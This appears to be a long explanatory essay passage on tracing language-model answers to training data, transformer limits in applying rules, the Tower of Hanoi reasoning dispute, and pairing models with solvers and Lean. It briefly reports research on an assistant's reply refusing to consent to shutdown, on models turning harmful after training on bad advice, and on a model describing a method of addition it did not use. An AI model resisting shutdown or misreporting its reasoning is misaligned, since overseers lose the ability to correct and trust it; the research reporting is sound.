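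The accuracy of these numbers depends on the approximation. Grosse and colleagues tested it by comparing its estimates with the effect of training the finished model a little more on a passage, using a penalty to keep the model close to its current state. The estimates correlated well with that effect, but the researchers didn't check them by retraining the model, so it remains unclear how closely the effect reflects the original training.

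In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards its own answer, and slightly away from it, then measure which training passages it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call finding the most influential training data a fundamental open problem.

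### Stating a fact and causing an answer

A passage can state a fact without much affecting the model's answer, or affect the answer without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues measured both with TrackStar, a type of influence function that compresses the gradient of the model's loss on each passage to 65,536 numbers. This let them search all 160 billion tokens of their model's training text, though the index took up 87 terabytes.

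Researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by meaning. Each method picked ten passages for each of 5,415 facts, and the researchers checked whether any of those passages stated the fact. They also gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
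|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Search by meaning (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

When asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The passage that TrackStar ranked as most influential was a profile of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political science professor in California, and it doesn't mention Shumye. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model doesn't know about the person and guesses from associations between names and nationalities.

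To check the answer, a reader needs a document that records where Shumye died, such as an encyclopedia entry. The professor's profile doesn't help with this, no matter how much it influenced the model.

A copyright holder might want either kind of document. The holder needs matching words to show that a model copied a text, but a measure of influence to claim payment for what the text contributed. Here, part of that payment would go to whoever wrote the professor's profile.

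Safety researchers mostly want to find the training documents that caused a bad answer, because removing a document that merely resembles the answer may not change the model's behaviour. Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage they found was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its human crew to stay. They take results like this as a sign that the model was imitating such stories rather than planning.

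Influence scores can also help change a model's behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied models that start behaving badly after training on examples of bad advice. Training on higher-scoring examples led to more of this behaviour, and training on lower-scoring ones to less. Picking examples by score worked better than picking them by how wrong and assertive they were, but the researchers couldn't work out what made some examples more harmful than others.

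As models improve, the training passages that cause an answer may more often be ones that state the fact. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar retrieved more passages stating the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer.

### Retraining without the documents

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining, which was feasible because their models were small. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed the Wikipedia sentences that mention both names, and also those that mention only one if that name was fairly rare. They trained one model on all of Wikipedia and another on what was left.

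Removing these sentences from the training text lowered accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but it changed more answers than that drop suggests. The original model got about 660 facts right. The model trained without the sentences got 261 of those wrong and roughly 160 others right. Some of these gains are artifacts of the multiple-choice test. For example, once Warsaw is gone from the training text, it no longer competes with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

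The model therefore still got about 60% of the facts right after the sentences that seemed to support them were removed. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the model may have guessed from other patterns. Chance may also explain some of the failures on the other 40%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that a model retrained from a different random start, with nothing removed, failed on about 14% of the facts that the original model had gotten right.

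Sindlinger and colleagues then ran influence functions on the 261 lost facts, where the removed sentences had apparently made a difference. Even with the best method, only 26% of the top ten results mentioned both names. Most of the others mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. The methods did better on some points of grammar, with up to 86% of the top results containing the right construction.

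Influence functions may score low here even when they work, because they find sentences that taught the model something useful without stating the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* supports this, since the documents whose removal did the most damage mostly did not state the facts. Some taught the model what kind of answer a question calls for. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues consider the methods unreliable enough to warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

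### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can also label the documents before training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. One document, labelled "bro-goo-aus-joh" after the surnames in it, stated where Lora Johnston works. The researchers continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents. They then used half of them to teach the model to answer questions and give the right label, and tested it on the other half.

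The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. When the labels were random numbers, the 47.3% fell to 39.8%. The software allowed only existing labels, so the model couldn't invent a source, but it could still name the wrong one.

Putting the label once at the end of each document didn't work by itself. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but this added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A version that added less text used the label once and had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the label. Training also required several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

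Each fact appeared in only one document, so the model learned it from that document. On the real web, a correct label would show only that a page states the fact, and the model might have learned it from many other pages.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to Wikipedia, other web pages and scientific papers. They labelled the documents and also trained the model on synthetic text that restates the facts in varied ways. They found that combining the model's own citations with retrieved ones made the model less sensitive to irrelevant search results.

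### Closed training data

Outsiders can't apply any of these methods to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Text matching requires the training corpus, influence functions require the corpus and the weights, and source labels require control over training. The developers publish neither the corpora nor the weights for these models, so independent researchers work with open models or train small ones. Their results may not carry over to much larger models, especially if the passages that state an answer are more often the ones that cause a model to give it as models grow.

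The developers could do much more themselves. Grosse and colleagues could study a 52-billion-parameter model because most of them worked at Anthropic, which had both the model and its training data. Text matching takes even less computation, and Liu and colleagues say it would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. The computation required therefore doesn't explain why the big commercial assistants lack such a search. Developers may be avoiding it for other reasons, such as Liu and colleagues' warning that it makes copyrighted text and personal information in the training data easier to find.

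## Applying explicit rules inside the model

A model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it, as Mancoridis and colleagues found with rhyme schemes. Some failures of this kind have a mathematical explanation. A language model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it outputs each token, and some rules take more steps as the input grows.

### What a single pass can compute

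Essentially all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. In each layer, the network uses a step called attention to bring information from earlier positions in the text into each position, then updates the list of numbers that represents that position. It does this for all positions at the same time, so a longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 80 layers goes through the same 80 layers in sequence to produce the next token, whether the input is a sentence or a novel.

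Theorists compare such a network to a circuit made of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve when the longest path from input to output, called the depth, stays the same for inputs of any length, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

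Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the proofs that a transformer's single pass stays within this class. The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers:

- With a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that has no MAJORITY gates.
- If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. Theorists usually assume this, because it gives the network roughly enough precision to number the positions. Numbering a million tokens takes 20 bits.
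- With unlimited precision it could do much more, but no real computer has that.

The MAJORITY gates are there because attention averages over many positions, and a circuit can't average without counting.

### Following five cups

A list of swaps is enough to show what a fixed number of rounds can't do. The example comes from Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. Put five cups in a row, A B C D E, and follow these instructions:

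- Swap the cups in places 1 and 3: C B A D E
- Swap the cups in places 3 and 5: C B E D A
- Swap the cups in places 4 and 2: C D E B A

Cup E ends up in third place. With a thousand swaps, the obvious method takes a thousand steps, one after another.

If each instruction in a list flips a light switch, the order doesn't matter, and a circuit of fixed depth can find the result by checking whether the number of flips is odd or even. If each instruction swaps two items instead, the order matters, so counting isn't enough. A network could still save time by combining neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combining neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 swaps and 10 for 1,024, so the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, though slowly.

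Nobody has proved that there is no cleverer method. Tracking five cups is "complete" for NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so a fixed-depth solution to the cup problem would yield one for every problem in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they do, no transformer can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. With four cups or fewer, a fixed depth is enough because the problem can be split into stages that can be solved by counting.

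The theorem is about lists of unlimited length, so it explains less about short ones. If each layer could combine neighbouring rearrangements once, 80 layers would handle lists far longer than any context window, so too few layers can't be the whole reason a large model loses track after ten swaps.

But small transformers do run into the limit. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained some on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. A random guess is therefore right 1.67% of the time. Without a chain of thought, models with two layers kept track of the objects' order for about 8 steps, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. Extra training signal didn't remove the limit, even when it included the right answer at every position.

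### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. To follow the cups, a model can write down the new order after every swap. Each pass then applies one swap to the latest order, which takes the same small amount of work however long the list is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds. Let TIME(t) be the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Let CoT(t) be those that some transformer can solve by writing t intermediate tokens. For an input of length n, and ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

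TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where ⊆ means that everything in the first class is also in the second. A transformer can therefore match the machine with one token per step. The table shows what follows for chains of different lengths, under standard conjectures.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, and it still can't tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
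| Proportional to n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it uses the chain as a log. At each step it does the following:

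1. It adds up all the earlier moves to work out which square of the tape the machine is on.
2. It finds the last time the machine was on that square.
3. It reads what the machine wrote there.

The construction uses idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture. It also does not account for the computation required, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

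He and colleagues tested the prediction on their small transformers. Models that wrote down every intermediate result were right 100% of the time on sequences of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the intermediate results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about chance. Models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than chance.

### What training finds

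These theorems show that some setting of the weights would work, but training may not find it. He and colleagues also tried a different set of 60 operations, for which the order still matters but a fixed-depth circuit is enough. Models trained without a chain got only a quarter of the 128-step problems right. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing the rest.

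Models can also learn different solutions to the same problem, some less reliable than others. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models trained to track rearrangements and found two methods. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements round by round, as described above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. They then used a version of the first method to choose among the rest. The second method often failed on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a model learned, although training it first on a related task could push it towards either one.

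Larger models also do much less than a chain of thought makes possible. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the five-object problem in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object and listed the result of applying each rotation to each orientation, so the model only had to look up one entry per rotation. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. With more than eight rotations, no model got more than 7.5% right.

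Mohsin and colleagues blame the training objective, because predicting the next token rewards text that fits its surroundings, whether or not it follows logically. This fairly describes pretraining, but reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards correct results directly. It can still reward a shortcut, such as the odd-or-even method, if the shortcut gives the right answer on the training problems.

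### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Early evidence of brittle rule-following came from problems slightly larger than usual or slightly altered. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen in training but failed on larger ones, although the schoolbook method is the same for both. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of worked solutions instead of learning the procedure.

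*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested language models on school mathematics. It turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and were usually lower than on the original questions. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one question, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, still lost about 17%.

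All these models are now obsolete. The o1-preview result already suggested that training models to reason reduces the problem, since weaker models lost far more accuracy. The kiwi question is also a little unfair, because a detail in a school problem usually matters, and a pupil might subtract the five too.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Some of the same Apple researchers started a much louder dispute in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

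To move n disks, first move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives

M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The rules stay the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

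The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model and size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and had a program check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. At around eight disks the models began to fail, and with more they solved nothing. Three details made the result seem worse than ordinary carelessness:

- The models wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.
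- Putting the full algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models still failed at about the same size.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. He wrote it largely with Claude Opus and made three objections to the experiment.

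**Output limits.** A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the solution for 15 disks takes roughly 328,000, five times the limit, and no model could have passed. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. One output included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early explains truncated lists, but not the illegal moves that the checking program found.

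In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat has three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked the models wrong on them. This was a clear mistake, but it doesn't affect the results on the smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and made an error by about the fourth move.

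Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Nearly all succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models can produce the rule in a usable form, but they may have remembered it, since the program is common in programming textbooks. It doesn't show that they can carry out the rule themselves, which the original experiment tested.

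Later experiments supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, giving it the current position of the disks at each step. This removed the need for a long answer, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, mostly because they got stuck moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

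Gemini did well on River Crossing once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. It solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve, and even one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Difficulty on River Crossing evidently depended less on the length of the solution than on how few correct moves were available at each point.

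*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits were not the main reason models failed on the Tower of Hanoi. The study allowed 30,000 tokens per solution.

A more mundane explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Performance then seems to collapse, although the model applies the rule equally well throughout. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy fell along the curve expected from accumulating random errors.

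A constant error rate per move fits most of the evidence better than the idea that models suddenly stop reasoning. It doesn't fully explain why Claude went wrong sooner with twelve disks than with ten, since the first mistake should then come at about the same point in both. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong when given the algorithm still isn't following the rule as a computer would. But a system that gave each move to separate model calls and then took a vote made over a million moves without an error, so engineering around the model can fix these errors.

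### How a model adds two numbers

The rule that a model states may also differ from the one it uses. Anthropic's March 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer, at about 92.
- The other works out the last digit exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

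The model then combines the two to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but the network used a different method. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Training didn't require the explanation to match the method, so a correct explanation is poor evidence that a model will apply the rule correctly to a new case.

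The model's actual method goes beyond memorisation, though. The same last-digit component was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number, which also required adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The network had learned a small rule and was using it in an unfamiliar setting. The method works only if the estimate falls within 5 of the right answer, which presumably gets harder as the numbers get longer.

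A model can use a chain of thought to work out its answer, which it can't do with an explanation written afterwards. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's chains with filler, its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, fell by 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences had almost no effect on the score, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain. The final answer usually appears in one of the sentences, so the model can find it even when they are out of order. The model clearly needs the chain here, but that doesn't prove the chain describes all the computation behind each step.

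### Unfamiliar rules and written instructions

Models have become much better at working out rules they haven't seen before. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows a few pairs of coloured grids that all follow the same hidden rule, such as "colour every closed shape according to its number of holes". The solver must apply that rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's own table.

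ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same surrounding software.

A rise from 3% to 95% in sixteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't apply abstract rules, even allowing for a company having reported its own score. How far the ability extends is less clear. Developers can train models on many similar puzzles, which makes the hidden rules more familiar than they look. The puzzles also test finding the right rule more than applying it hundreds of times.

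Models did much worse in early 2026 on tests that require many exact steps on newly generated problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) had two frontier models evaluate circuits of varying depth. On the deep circuits, they got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could run code. Panda and colleagues found the same weakness with their step-by-step procedures. Neither experiment included the models released in the second half of 2026. The progress on ARC-AGI-2 is a reason not to assume those models would do as badly.

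Many practical rules are written policies, which are short but full of exceptions. In τ-bench, a test from 2024, a model plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline and must follow the company's written policy while a simulated customer makes requests. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task eight times in a row was below 25%.

Newer models can apply such policies more cleverly than the people who wrote the test expected. In a later version of the test, an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, and the expected response was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy let the customer upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the test marked this as a failure. The model had followed the policy's wording, but an airline might object, since the rule was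 presumably meant to stop such changes.

IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, tests simpler instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word at least three times. Its 58 kinds of constraint differ from those in IFEval, the older standard test. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Developers had apparently trained their models to follow the familiar kinds of instruction, and part of that skill didn't carry over to new ones. Both models are now well behind the most capable ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants.

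### Marcus's argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks can generalise a rule only within the range of their training examples. In his simplest demonstration, a network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. A person who sees 0010 → 0010 and 1100 → 1100 will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network gives 1110.

This happens because the network learns each output digit separately. In training, the last digit was always 0, so the network learned to output 0 there, and nothing it learned about copying the other digits carried over. Marcus concludes in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind needs variables, symbols that can stand for anything, so that "copy x" works for every x. Conventional programs have variables, but Marcus doubts that networks acquire them just by seeing more examples. In June 2025 he took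 the Hanoi results as confirmation.

The GPT-3 multiplication experiment and the gap between IFEval and IFBench both fit his argument almost perfectly. Training on more data can make the problem less visible without solving it, because fewer questions then fall outside the training range.

The best reply is that a model with a chain of thought can solve a larger problem using the same kinds of steps it saw in training. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires the same one-digit products and carries as multiplying two 3-digit numbers, only more of them. If the model has learned each step and can keep track of where it is, it can handle sizes it has never seen. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can represent such procedures, and *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims to prove that they can learn them through training.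 Marcus's copying network couldn't work in steps because it had to produce its whole answer at once.

This reply refutes the claim that networks can never apply a rule beyond their training range. It doesn't show how reliably today's models do so, and Qwen3 failed to keep its place after a few table lookups. Giving developers' newest models the five-object test without tools, at lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000, would make it easier to judge whether the failure is one of principle. Accuracy would decline smoothly as the list grew if a model had learned the rule but sometimes slipped, whereas it would drop abruptly just past the short cases if the model had learned only those.

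Marcus accepts that many people would also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers for this reason, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. By that standard, a language model that used a program to solve the puzzle would not have failed.

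## Passing rules to programs, solvers and proof checkers

A language model that makes mistakes when solving the Tower of Hanoi move by move can usually write a short program that solves it. Many systems now divide the work this way. The model turns a request into something exact, such as a program, a set of logical constraints or a formal statement, and ordinary software runs or checks it. The software can follow hundreds of steps without losing track, but it works only on what the model gave it, which may not be what the user meant.

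### A benefits rule, from sentence to solver

A made-up heating grant has this rule: "Households with a yearly income under £20,000 qualify. Households with savings above £16,000 do not, unless a member is over 80." Mrs Hale is 84 and lives alone on £14,000 a year, with savings of £30,000.

The model picks out the quantities and writes the rule as a formula. Let I be the household's income, S its savings, E the statement that a member is over 80, and G the statement that the household qualifies. Then

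G ↔ (I < 20,000) ∧ (S ≤ 16,000 ∨ E)

where ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

The system passes the formula and the facts to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make all the statements true at once. The solver returns "sat" and an example if such values exist, and "unsat" if they don't. To check whether Mrs Hale qualifies, the system adds the claim that she doesn't and runs the solver. Her income is under the limit, and her age makes the second bracket true despite her savings, so the formula forces G to be true, which contradicts the added claim. The solver returns "unsat", which proves that she qualifies.

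| Added to the rule | Solver output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale's facts; she does not qualify | unsat | She qualifies |
| Income £14,000, nobody over 80, savings unknown; the household qualifies | sat, with S = 0 | It may qualify |
| The same facts; the household does not qualify | sat, with S = 16,001 | It may not, so the facts don't settle the case |
| A member is over 80; the household does not qualify | sat, with I = 20,000 and S = 0 | The rule can refuse people over 80 |

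The two middle queries show that a solver can establish that it lacks a fact, which language models do unreliably. The last query covers every possible household, which a list of test cases can't. An official could use the example to decide whether the rule should refuse that household. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

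### Running code and checking guesses

The simplest design is code execution, in which the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it. This guarantees only that the output is what the program computes. Even so, code execution took the two frontier models from 1% to 88% on deep circuits. But a program that leaves out the exception for people over 80 will run without error and refuse Mrs Hale. Belle similarly argues in *Beyond Large Language Models* that code execution lets a system calculate instead of guessing, but doesn't eliminate hallucination.

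Another design lets the model guess and has separate software test the guess. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who doubts that language models can plan, is its best-known advocate. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes the loop:

1. The model proposes a plan, such as a list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi.
2. External critics test it against a formal description of what each action requires and changes.
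3. If a critic finds a fault, the system returns the criticism to the model, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the system runs out of attempts.

If the critics are sound, any plan they accept is correct according to their description, but the model is not guaranteed to produce such a plan. The model may also help people write the description, and any mistake in it would carry over into every plan.

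Kambhampati insists on external critics because, as he argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), language models both accept wrong solutions and reject right ones when they check their own work. Even a small rate of wrong acceptances makes the accepted solutions much less reliable. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, 44 independent attempts with a sound checker give a 99% chance of a correct solution, and the checker rejects every wrong one.

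If a checker accepts every right solution but also 5% of wrong ones, the solutions it accepts become less reliable as problems get harder. When a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, 1,000 attempts produce 100 right solutions and 900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 45 of the wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted solutions are wrong. When the model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, 83% are wrong.

### Proofs in Lean

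Microsoft developed the programming language Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians have since adopted it for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks that a proof follows from basic axioms without gaps.

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* includes an easy problem from an American school contest, which is to prove that x − p = 2 − 2p, given that x < 2 and |x − 2| = p. Since x − 2 is negative, |x − 2| equals 2 − x. So p = 2 − x, which means x = 2 − p, and subtracting p gives 2 − 2p. In Lean, the model had to come up with the equation for |x − 2| on its own, and standard routines handled most of the rest. A wrong guess wastes some time but can't produce a false theorem, because Lean's kernel rejects it.

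This makes proving theorems a bit like playing a board game, since a program can tell whether the player has won. Reinforcement learning does well at such games. After eight rounds of retraining on its own successful proofs, OpenAI's early prover solved 41.2% of a set of school olympiad problems, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took the idea much further. It learned by searching for proofs in Lean and training on the ones it found (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). For the hardest problems, it also trained on many variants of each problem before returning to the original. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score (Nature Asia, 2025). People had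 translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers, however long the proof is. A language model's confidence in its own argument gives no such guarantee. But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is new or interesting. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, which Lean would also have accepted.

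### When the translation is wrong

The kernel also can't tell whether the formal statement means what the user meant. A model that drops the exception from the grant rule writes

G ↔ (I < 20,000) ∧ (S ≤ 16,000)

and the solver then proves, without any error of its own, that Mrs Hale doesn't qualify.

Wrong translations have been common even in mathematics, where the wording is unusually precise. In 2022 Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that a language model translated 25.3% of a sample of competition problems perfectly into the formal language Isabelle. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, AlphaProof's translator turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements and succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time. That was good enough for training, because a mistranslated problem can still be used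 for practice. Mistranslation is worse for a user, who may get a proof of a different question from the one they asked, because the proof makes the answer look certain.

Some errors come from the formal language's conventions. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they don't include −2. A translation that picks the wrong type of number can look right but mean something else. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every statement follows from them. If two clauses of a benefits policy contradict each other, a solver will "prove" both that Mrs Hale qualifies and that she doesn't. The system should therefore check the rules for contradictions first.

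A translation can also change how hard a problem is. Pupils in the school contest had to find x − p, but the Lean version gives the answer and requires only a proof.

A solver can help find translation errors if the system has two independent translations of the same rule. The solver searches for a household that the two formulas treat differently. If one translation includes the exception and the other omits it, the solver might return a household with an income of 0, savings of £16,001 and a member over 80. An official can say what should happen to that household without knowing any logic. The method fails if both translations contain the same misreading, which is a danger when the same model wrote both.

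Published error rates are harder to find for law and policy. Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy for a service that translates a company's written policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. This figure is Amazon's own best case, and it doesn't measure how often the service would misread an unfamiliar policy.

Law is also likely to cause more trouble than mathematics because people have more to check. A famous theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands of pages to prove, so people need to check only those lines and can leave the rest to software. In a benefits code, the rules are long, but the reasoning about any one household is short. People therefore have to check a long translation, which takes much of the effort that automation was supposed to save.

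Large formal libraries have the same problem. According to Mehta, the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The kernel can check all the proofs, but not whether each definition matches the one in the book. A wrong definition may make a later theorem false, which would expose the mistake, or it may go unnoticed.

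### From olympiad problems to research

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, the gold-medal systems at the 2025 Olympiad worked in ordinary language, and people graded their proofs. Systems evidently no longer needed formal language to find proofs at that level.

Progress on harder problems was even faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Its corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so human experts also make mistakes in this kind of work. However, FrontierMath grades final answers,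 and a model can reach a right answer through an argument that isn't a valid proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs and conceded that some of the others could contain errors.

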